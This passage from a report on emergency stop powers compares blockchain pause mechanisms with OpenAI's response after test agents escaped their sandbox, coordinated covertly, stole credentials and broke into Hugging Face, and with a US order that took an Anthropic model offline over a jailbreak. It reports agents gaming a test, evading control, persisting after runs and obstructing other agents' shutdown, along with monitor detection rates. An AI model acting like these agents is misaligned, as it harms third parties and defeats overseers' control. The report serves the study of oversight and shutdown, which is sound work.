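It is less clear whether a person ordered that pause. In January 2025, the security firm Hypernative (2025) had proposed connecting its attack-detection software to the shared wallet of Balancer's emergency council. The council's members would approve a single instruction in advance, and the software could then pause pools without asking them. One forum member noticed that the software might be able to pause programs that weren't pools. Hypernative changed the software to look up each pool's address in Balancer's records, and had it audited.

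ForkLog reports that the system worked automatically in November. Rekt's *Balancer* adds that it triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every version 6 pool Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. Elem and Talmon call this an "auto-pause" in one passage but write in another that the team triggered it after Hypernative detected the attack. An automatic pause seems more likely, since Hypernative had built the software for this purpose. But 20 minutes is a long time for software, and someone may have confirmed the attack first. If nobody did, the software was acting automatically on a council's authority. Elem and Talmon's classification has no separate category for this combination, and they list it under key-holders.

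Other people tried to stop the same thieves in other ways. The table combines accounts by Elem and Talmon, Rekt and CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*:

| Where | Who acted | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berachain | Network operators | Halted the whole network about two hours after the attack began | A friendly hacker had intercepted about $12 million and promised to return it |
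| Sonic | Key-holders | Froze the suspected accounts within two hours | 78.5% of the money escaped |
| StakeWise | Emergency council of seven | Destroyed stolen tokens and issued replacements | Recovered $20.7 million |
| Gnosis | A board, then a vote | Blocked transfers out of the network, then changed its rules about a month later | Recovered $9.4 million |

Sonic's freeze blocked direct transfers from the attacker's account, but the attacker had signed permissions that let another account move the money. Cutting off an AI agent has the same weakness if the agent has already handed work to other programs.

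Nobody could pause some of the older pools that the thieves hadn't reached yet, so the security firm Certora worked with Balancer to remove $4.1 million from them before the thieves could.

### Pause powers that expire

An expiry date limits how long anyone can misuse a pause. Balancer warned in 2024 that someone might coerce the holders of the four-year pause power into pausing pools and removing everyone else's right to restart them. Depositors could still withdraw their money, but the exchange would stop working. In version 6 pools, a pause still in force when the pause window closes ends automatically six months later.

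A fixed expiry date can end a pause power before the code is safe. Elem and Talmon recommend that the power expire only after the project has passed security milestones, such as a mathematical proof that the code behaves as intended. Passing a milestone is better evidence of safety than reaching a date, though they caution that audits mainly look for known kinds of mistake. They also recommend that councils be regularly reauthorised.

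Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run a blockchain, has designed two tighter limits on the power to pause. Lido's *gate seal* describes a pause that a committee can use only once and that expires if unused. At worst, a corrupt committee could block withdrawals for 14 days, and token-holders could vote to end the block sooner. Lido's *circuit breaker* describes a scheme in which the holder of the power must regularly send a "heartbeat" transaction to keep it. Each heartbeat proves that the holder can still sign, so it also serves as a drill. This is roughly the reverse of the dead man's switch on a train, because a holder who misses the deadline loses the power to stop the system and can't restore it alone. A project that uses this design needs someone to watch for missed heartbeats, or it could discover during an attack that nobody can pause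 it.

Councils also have to act quickly. Balancer cut the number of signatures required from its seven-member council from four to three to speed up responses, according to its *Emergency subDAO*. If each member independently had an even chance of answering within ten minutes, this change would raise the council's chance of acting in time from 50% to 77%. However, a thief would then need to steal only three keys instead of four.

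The council had earlier found that it could stop the pools but not restart them. On 24 June 2023, it put all pools of one type into a restricted "recovery mode" after a report of a flaw that Balancer's developers could not immediately confirm or rule out. The investigation soon suggested that many of the pools could run safely, so stopping all of them may have been unnecessary. According to Goverland's *Grant emergencyDAO disable recovery mode on Weighted and ComposableStable pools*, the council then had to ask token-holders for the right to restore normal service. Requiring a second body to approve a restart can be a useful safeguard, but here it seems to have been an oversight, and the council can now restore service itself.

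After the 2025 theft, Hypernative asked to extend its automatic pause to the third version of Balancer, and the proposal went to a vote on 9–13 January 2026 (Alea Research, 2026). The new power covers single pools and, in the worst case, the central program that holds the money on each network. Hypernative and Balancer tested it by pausing real pools that hardly anyone used, then put it into service. One forum member wrote that partners were waiting for it before they deposited more money. If that is typical after a large theft, a power to pause can attract depositors, and having it would be a net benefit even when it is not used.

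### Sui's freeze and the vote that followed

On 22 May 2025, a thief took more than $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators are the operators who process Sui's transactions. Many of them identified two accounts that held stolen money and began ignoring every transaction from those accounts, according to a Sui Foundation statement in Digital Money Box's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* (2025). This trapped $162 million, but the thief had already moved the rest elsewhere.

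Freezing the money didn't return it, because only the thief could authorise a transfer from those accounts. Cetus asked for a vote on changing Sui's software to allow a transfer without the thief's approval, and Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* sets out the rules. Validators could vote yes, no or abstain, and each vote counted in proportion to the validator's stake, the tokens people had placed with it. The Foundation excluded its own stake to stay neutral. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and those voting yes had more stake than those voting no.

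Voting opened on 27 May and ended two days later, the earliest date the rules allowed. Coinlive reports that 90.9% of the stake voted yes, 1.5% abstained and 7.2% didn't take part, so less than 0.5% voted no. By then a week had passed since the theft, and the thief would have had ample time to take all the money if it hadn't been frozen.

The change let a new account act as the thief's two accounts, but only for two transactions that the proposers would publish in advance. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures, with two keys each for Cetus, the Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec. The Foundation intended to sign only if the others couldn't, so in normal use every payment needed the agreement of two independent holders, Cetus and OtterSec.

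Sui used a fast, reversible freeze to keep the money in place and left the permanent step to a slower vote. The payroll company could likewise freeze its agent first and review the case afterwards.

One drawback of this order is that the validators acted before anyone had given them a mandate, and a network that can ignore a thief's transactions could do the same to any other user. A scan by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, cited by Elem and Talmon, found that 16 of 166 blockchains could already freeze funds and that another 19 could add the ability with minor changes.

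Voting to reverse a theft can also divide a community. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares Sui's decision with one on Ethereum in 2016, after a thief attacked an investment fund called The DAO. The community changed the network's records to return the money, and opponents kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic. Elem and Talmon give this intervention a score of 100%, but the score measures only the money, not the split in the community.

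### MakerDAO's shutdown module

MakerDAO (now called Sky), the project behind the dollar-linked currency Dai, let its token-holders shut down the whole system without a vote. Holders could send tokens to its Emergency Shutdown Module, and the shutdown could begin once the total reached a threshold, originally 50,000 tokens or about 5% of the supply. This was a k-of-n rule that counted tokens instead of people. Once shut down, the system would unwind its loans and return the assets behind the currency to users.

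Holders couldn't get back the tokens they paid in to trigger a shutdown, which discouraged frivolous ones. At an illustrative price of $1,000 each, 50,000 tokens would cost $50 million. This cost also discouraged justified shutdowns, because a few holders would pay for a benefit that everyone shared. It wouldn't deter an attacker who could make more than $50 million by betting on the currency's collapse.

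Sky has since retired the module, which Elem and Talmon interpret as a response to the risk of malicious triggering and the immense work of unwinding everything at once. They also report that no major project has carried out a full shutdown by vote in a crisis, so nobody knows how well one would work. MakerDAO did successfully use a vote for a smaller problem in March 2023, when the digital dollar USDC lost its fixed price and token-holders voted on emergency limits for the one function that exchanged it for Dai.

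### Whom a token vote represents

Most token votes give one vote to each token rather than each person, which weakens Elem and Talmon's comparison of token-holder voting to direct democracy. One person with 100,000 tokens has as much say as a thousand people with 100 each. Low turnout concentrates power further. If holders of 10% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 5% of the supply can decide the result alone.

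Turnout on Sui was over 92% of stake, which doesn't show how many people supported the decision. Ordinary holders could influence the vote by moving their tokens to a validator who agreed with them, but few probably did so in two days.

Attackers have won votes with tokens they held only briefly, using flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction. Projects can protect themselves by counting only tokens that people held before the vote began, and by waiting before they carry out the result. Lido's documents allow about ten days for two consecutive votes, at least four more for a compulsory delay, and seven for analysis and coordination. The total is about three weeks, which is too slow to stop a theft in progress.

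People can deposit money in a program without owning the tokens that govern it, so those with the most to lose may have no vote. After the Balancer theft, Xeonus and 0xDanko's *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* proposed how to return about $8 million that rescuers had recovered. Depositors would have 180 days to claim their share and would have to release Balancer from liability for the theft. Token-holders could later decide what to do with any unclaimed money.

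One depositor objected that owners who missed the announcement would lose money rightfully theirs, and said they would vote against the plan if they could. Another forum member wanted Balancer to send the money straight back. A supporter of the proposal replied that many of the old accounts were probably abandoned, and that sharing out the unclaimed money could help more victims. Both sides had a case, but the voters were choosing terms that would protect their own project from the people it owed. Giving depositors votes in proportion to their losses would have included the victims, although the largest depositors would still have had the most say.

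## OpenAI's emergency stop after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like a blockchain project's key-holders, OpenAI could act without asking anyone, but it began stopping the tests only six days after the attack had ended. It has since adopted a rule that staff must pause an AI system within half an hour of a serious alarm unless they can establish that the alarm is false.

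### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the test would measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model trained to be persistent drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

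OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that a server meant to supply them with software packages could also carry messages between them and reach the internet for them.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the software would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

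| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the package server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
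| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face had noticed the attack with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described the attacker as an autonomous group of agents but could not say which model powered them. By then the agents had gained administrator access to several groups of servers and copied private source code. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests.

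OpenAI learned of its own role in the breach almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating the 19 July alert. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because an attacker had used them.

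### Which step was slow

Detection appears to have been the slowest step. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, but OpenAI's security tool didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, more than eight days later. That alarm was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not on Hugging Face. OpenAI already used AI monitors on many of its models, but it hadn't run them on these tests.

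But OpenAI had detected the problem well before the attack. On 27 June its staff knew that agents in the test were passing messages through the package server and using it to probe the network, and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The team that had noticed the message board in May hadn't made its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. The decision step therefore failed two weeks before the breach, even though people at OpenAI already knew most of the relevant facts.

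Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, though. OpenAI took the package server offline on 5 July, repaired the flaw it had found, cleared the message board as a side effect, and restarted the tests two days later. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet by another route. Staff at the Salem nuclear plant made a similar mistake in 1983, when they restarted the reactor without realising that its automatic trip had failed. OpenAI's restart was probably as damaging as its earlier decision not to stop.

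On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stopped test. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a server and created an administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent understanding the alert and how much was spent deciding what to do.

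The shutdown took days to carry out. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down what it believed were all uses of the research model and closely related models, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Its engineers are now building a tool to halt tests across the company by task or type of agent, which suggests that they had no quick way to do this in July.

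All three of OpenAI's security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed the response. The attackers also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Safeguards caused another delay when Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands. The providers' filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. These were false stops under automated control during an emergency. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

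### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Under OpenAI's new procedure, AI monitors review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If a monitor finds something worrying, it alerts security staff and researchers, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

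The rule requires staff to justify continuing a test, so they should pause it if they are unsure. On 27 June they asked whether they needed to stop the test, which made uncertainty a reason to continue. The rule resembles a default stop, but so far it exists only as an instruction to staff, and the agents keep running if everyone misses the page. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test when nobody responds within a short time, which would make the procedure a real default stop.

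If the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face had triggered an alert, a pause after a full 30 minutes of deliberation would have come too late to keep the first credentials from spreading, but early enough to prevent nearly everything that followed. The agents extracted those secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and posted credentials on their message board 26 minutes later, but they didn't run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

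The actual delay could reach an hour, because OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for a monitor's finding to reach staff. Future agents may also need less time than these did.

A more awkward gap is that the 30-minute rule is about false alarms, and the alarm on 27 June was true. Staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and didn't think it called for a stop. Someone could make the same judgement today and argue that the rule doesn't apply. The number of minutes may matter less than the list OpenAI says it is writing of behaviours that require escalation. The list is to include attempts to get round security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level of severity.

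The harm from false stops depends on how often the monitors are wrong, a rate that OpenAI's accounts don't include. If a test had 20,000 agents and the monitors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get 20 false pages and, at half an hour each, spend ten hours on them. People who have just dismissed 19 alarms may not check the next one carefully. Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the automatic e-mails that might have warned them before their trading software went wrong.

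Pausing a test does little harm, however, because OpenAI can usually run it again. If only one alarm in 20 is real, pausing every time is better if missing a real incident does more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. A break-in at another company does far more than 19 times as much harm as losing a few hours of computing. Pausing at every alarm would be harder to justify for an agent that customers rely on, such as one moving a hospital's records.

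Full autonomy would make this automated control by taking the decision away from staff. A reactor shuts down automatically at a published pressure, but people can't easily predict what an AI monitor will flag as dangerous. AI monitors miss some dangerous behaviour, flag some harmless behaviour and may share blind spots with the models they watch. Automatic shutdown seems safest where the sign of danger can be measured almost directly, for example when an agent in a sealed sandbox connects to the internet. Staff could then decide the less clear cases, such as an agent whose reasoning sounds deceptive.

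### Would the monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if they had been running in July. This is believable because agents reached the internet three days before the breach and broke out of their sandbox two days before it. They also wrote openly about their doubts. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and another called the message board's activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

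But OpenAI made this assessment after the event. It says it used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot the behaviour involved. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, their success on the July records is weaker evidence that they would catch other attacks. A better test would use a different kind of attack, which the monitors' designers hadn't studied. Without a false-alarm rate, it is also impossible to tell how selective the monitors are, since a monitor that flagged everything would have caught this attack too.

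Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns paging staff, who had already received an alert on 27 June. An earlier page would have prevented the breach only if the people who answered it had stopped the test and kept it stopped until they understood the cause.

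### Anthropic's greater emphasis on detection

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses AI systems to monitor its AI systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company has focused more on finding out whether the monitors detect sabotage than on having them shut anything down. When they flag something, Anthropic can pause a risky action and alert a person, who decides what to do.

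Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each, and published the results in a risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in all ten runs, caught eight in all ten, and caught the other 12 in some runs but not others, so its average detection rate must have been between 23% and 47%. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be quite different.

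These figures matter for OpenAI's approach too, because a 30-minute deadline doesn't help when no monitor reports the attack. Better detection wouldn't have changed the decision on 27 June, however, because staff already had an alert but had no duty to stop. A company needs both reliable detection and a duty to stop, and Anthropic's results suggest that detection is still the weaker of the two. Publishing the results was also useful, because a company that knows its monitors miss half of a set of attacks has a reason to add other protections, such as limits on what an agent can access.

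Mistakenly holding up a single risky action disrupts much less than mistakenly shutting down a whole test. OpenAI offers its customers something similar, a mode in which a second model reviews certain actions before they happen. In a preliminary check on records from the July attack, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI hadn't used it in the tests.

### When a stop order doesn't stop everything

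Pausing an agent usually means instructing a framework, the software that developers use to connect a model with its tools. Frameworks offer functions such as "pause", "cancel" and "require approval". In 2026 tests of six widely used open-source frameworks, all six let some activity continue after one of these functions took effect, contrary to what a developer would reasonably assume.

The most common fault arose when an agent requested several actions at once. Suppose the payroll agent asks to e-mail a report and delete a folder as part of a plan awaiting a manager's approval. The framework holds back the deletion while she reads the request but sends the e-mail, so the report has already gone out if she rejects the plan. All five frameworks with an approval step had this fault. Some actions also continued after a cancellation or time limit, and some happened twice when a paused run resumed.

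With live AI models in control, actions slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs, or about 18%. That figure probably overstates the everyday problem, because on more realistic tasks the models tended to make changes one at a time, and the fault did not appear. Sending every action through a gate outside the framework blocked all the violations the tests measured and added about a thousandth of a second to each action. The gate works only if the agent cannot act without going through it. A limit on the orders leaving Knight Capital's router would have worked on the same principle.

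The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that likewise works externally, by blocking the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it on one request, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the kill order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

Other agents can also obstruct a shutdown. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These experimental rates don't show how often this would happen in normal use. Still, agents in the July attack had come to treat one another as colleagues, and hundreds of them shared tools and took on tasks for the group. Stopping such agents one by one would give the rest time to react, which is a reason to cut them all off at once and from outside.

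Stopping the agents doesn't remove what they leave behind. In July some of them set up automatic processes to report back to the message board after their runs had ended. On 19 July agents based on a different model found keys left from the earlier attack and used them to become administrators again. OpenAI had to disable 311 storage areas that held messages, delete 22 administrator accounts and rebuild a group of servers. Lu's proposal to record everything an agent starts, and to cancel it all at once, would have made the cleanup easier.

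### What a company can do alone

In July, OpenAI's staff could read the agents' reasoning, knew which test they were taking and could switch off the machines. No regulator or court could have matched those advantages. Hugging Face could see the attack but not its source. A government official who wanted to stop the attack would have needed OpenAI's help, but on 13 July OpenAI didn't know that the agents were its own.

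Yet Hugging Face ended the attack itself, before OpenAI acted. OpenAI had far more information, but it had let the tests run for two weeks after its first security alert. People who suffer harm have a strong reason to look for it, whereas for OpenAI the agents' odd behaviour was one of many problems in a busy research programme.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in continuing the tests, since each delay to testing can delay a product. Its report does not show that this influenced the staff on 27 June, who may have just misjudged the danger. But the company bears the cost of every pause, and it also sets the alarm threshold, decides whether an alarm is false and approves the restart, so it could become more willing to dismiss alarms over time.

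The training pauses that followed are mixed evidence on whether a company will stop itself when stopping is expensive. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says this came at significant cost and delayed its research. No law or court required the pause, which went well beyond the model that had led the attack. This counts against the view that a company will never make an expensive stop voluntarily.

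However, the pause came after a public embarrassment, which may have made continuing damaging to the company too. OpenAI chose when to stop, which work to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume. It paused training again in September. A second pause so soon suggests that the company had become more willing to stop, but also that the August work hadn't solved the problem.

Outsiders have no formal role in any of these decisions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. OpenAI calls the committee independent, but it is part of the same organisation. METR's investigators had unusually generous access, with six days on the premises and about 1,300 records of agents' work. However, OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say they noted any important removal. They also admit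 that, while writing, they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents as well, and whether a company's planned remedies would work. Schneier asks why the US authorities haven't charged OpenAI under computer-crime law. These steps would put pressure on a company after an incident but wouldn't give outsiders a way to stop one in progress.

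One modest change would let an outside report start the 30-minute clock. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, although it isn't clear when. Victims could send such evidence to OpenAI's on-call staff, who would have to pause the matching tests unless they could rule out a connection. This would give outsiders some influence without access to OpenAI's machines. OpenAI would still make the final decision, which is one reason the breach also prompted bills to give governments a power of their own.

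## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to keep foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way of telling who was foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for every customer in the world. This was centralised control by an outside authority, although the department hadn't ordered a worldwide shutdown.

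### From launch to return in 22 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

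At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running.

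Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and lifted the ban on Anthropic's foreign staff using it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed unavailable to customers until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

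### An export licence as an off switch

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Under its rules, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Disclosures to US citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private, without the public consultation a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China, but never one this broad.

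The letter cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second applies when an export might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order was much broader and applied just as fully to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian programmer.

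It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau advised companies that remote use of software isn't an export if they hand over no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

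The department could reply in two ways. It could argue that a rival can acquire some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules on deemed exports leave out the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. The department could also argue that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. However, he was writing before the letter became public, and the letter restricted the models themselves, not dangerous answers.

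The department's case looks reasonable when applied to foreign employees who handle the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but weak when applied to ordinary users. An American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge on 23 June to strike down the order, but Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

### Why Americans lost access too

In law the order applied only to foreigners. In practice it applied to everyone who used the two models:

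| Who | Needed a licence from 12 June | Lost access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User in France | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian employee of a US customer | Yes | Yes |
| US permanent resident born abroad | No | Yes |
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Yes |

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have satisfied it. A fairly good nationality check wouldn't have either. If a model had 100 million foreign users and the check wrongly cleared one in a thousand, the company would still be giving 100,000 people access without a licence. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have collected passports from willing customers, but the order took effect immediately.

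The exemption of 26 June was much easier to carry out. It named organisations and covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to check whether an account belonged to a listed organisation. The problem with the original order could also arise with the payroll agent. If a regulator told the company to keep the agent away from European employees' records, and the files weren't sorted by country, the company would have to stop the agent altogether.

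Officials may not have minded that the shutdown was worldwide. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The shutdown withdrew the model, though the government had not ordered that. It is unclear whether Lutnick foresaw this when he signed the letter.

### The suspected way round the safeguards

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that jailbreaking Fable could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to act, so the government imposed export controls as a last resort. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

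Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes something much milder. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company had then given the same task to eight other models, including weaker ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

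If that is right, switching off Fable took almost nothing away from attackers, and the order was a false stop. More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter, adding that the order was depriving defenders of a good tool, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what was in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have got more out of the same technique. Someone who thought the demonstration dangerous could instead conclude from the comparison that the government should have restricted the other eight models too.

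Anthropic's conduct before the order is disputed too. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that the company brushed off the White House's concerns. Officials also complained that it had released Fable without waiting for a government clearinghouse that might have reviewed it. The review scheme was voluntary. President Trump had created it by executive order only on 2 June, and the clearinghouse didn't exist yet.

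Anthropic eventually changed the model's safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of attempts and passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the government's order ended partly because Anthropic accepted more mistaken blocks by an automatic filter.

### What the government didn't explain

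On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Few of these questions have answers in the public record yet.

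Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, answered questions from a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

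That answer is puzzling, because Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought that strong safeguards were still too weak for this model, or Anthropic may have made CAISI's view sound more favourable than it was. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without CAISI's own findings.

### What Anthropic agreed to

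Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Lutnick listed three promises Anthropic made in return for the end of the controls. It would look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

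Most of this has little to do with Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered some of it anyway, but it was negotiating while its best product was off the market. A government that can stop a model can also bargain over the restart, and the letter of 12 June set no limit on what the US government could ask for.

One result of the episode is a severity scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale could make a future order easier to justify by giving officials something to cite besides their own judgement,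 although the companies writing it might face such an order themselves.

### Fast to stop, slow to restart

Anthropic complied with the order within hours, on a Friday evening, whereas OpenAI needed days to find and stop every copy of its research model in July. However, the government only had to get a company to close a service that customers had been using for three days. It didn't have to find an agent that had hidden copies of itself. Restarting the service took about two and a half weeks.

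The power used here is among the least predictable in this report. Traders know that a 7% fall will halt the US stock market, but developers could not have looked up which jailbreak would lead to a ban. Lutnick kept this discretion when he eased the order, reserving the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

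Having one person in charge made the order less rigid, because Lutnick could relax it in stages as the talks went on. But the first version was crude. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Hardly anyone outside the department had a say in the order. Kessler confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed it, and said that the law doesn't require them to review this kind of letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so a company's request to export something gets more scrutiny within government than the order blocking this model did. Customers had no hearing, and allied governments, which lost tools they had been using for cyber defence, had no formal role, even though the order was aimed at foreigners.

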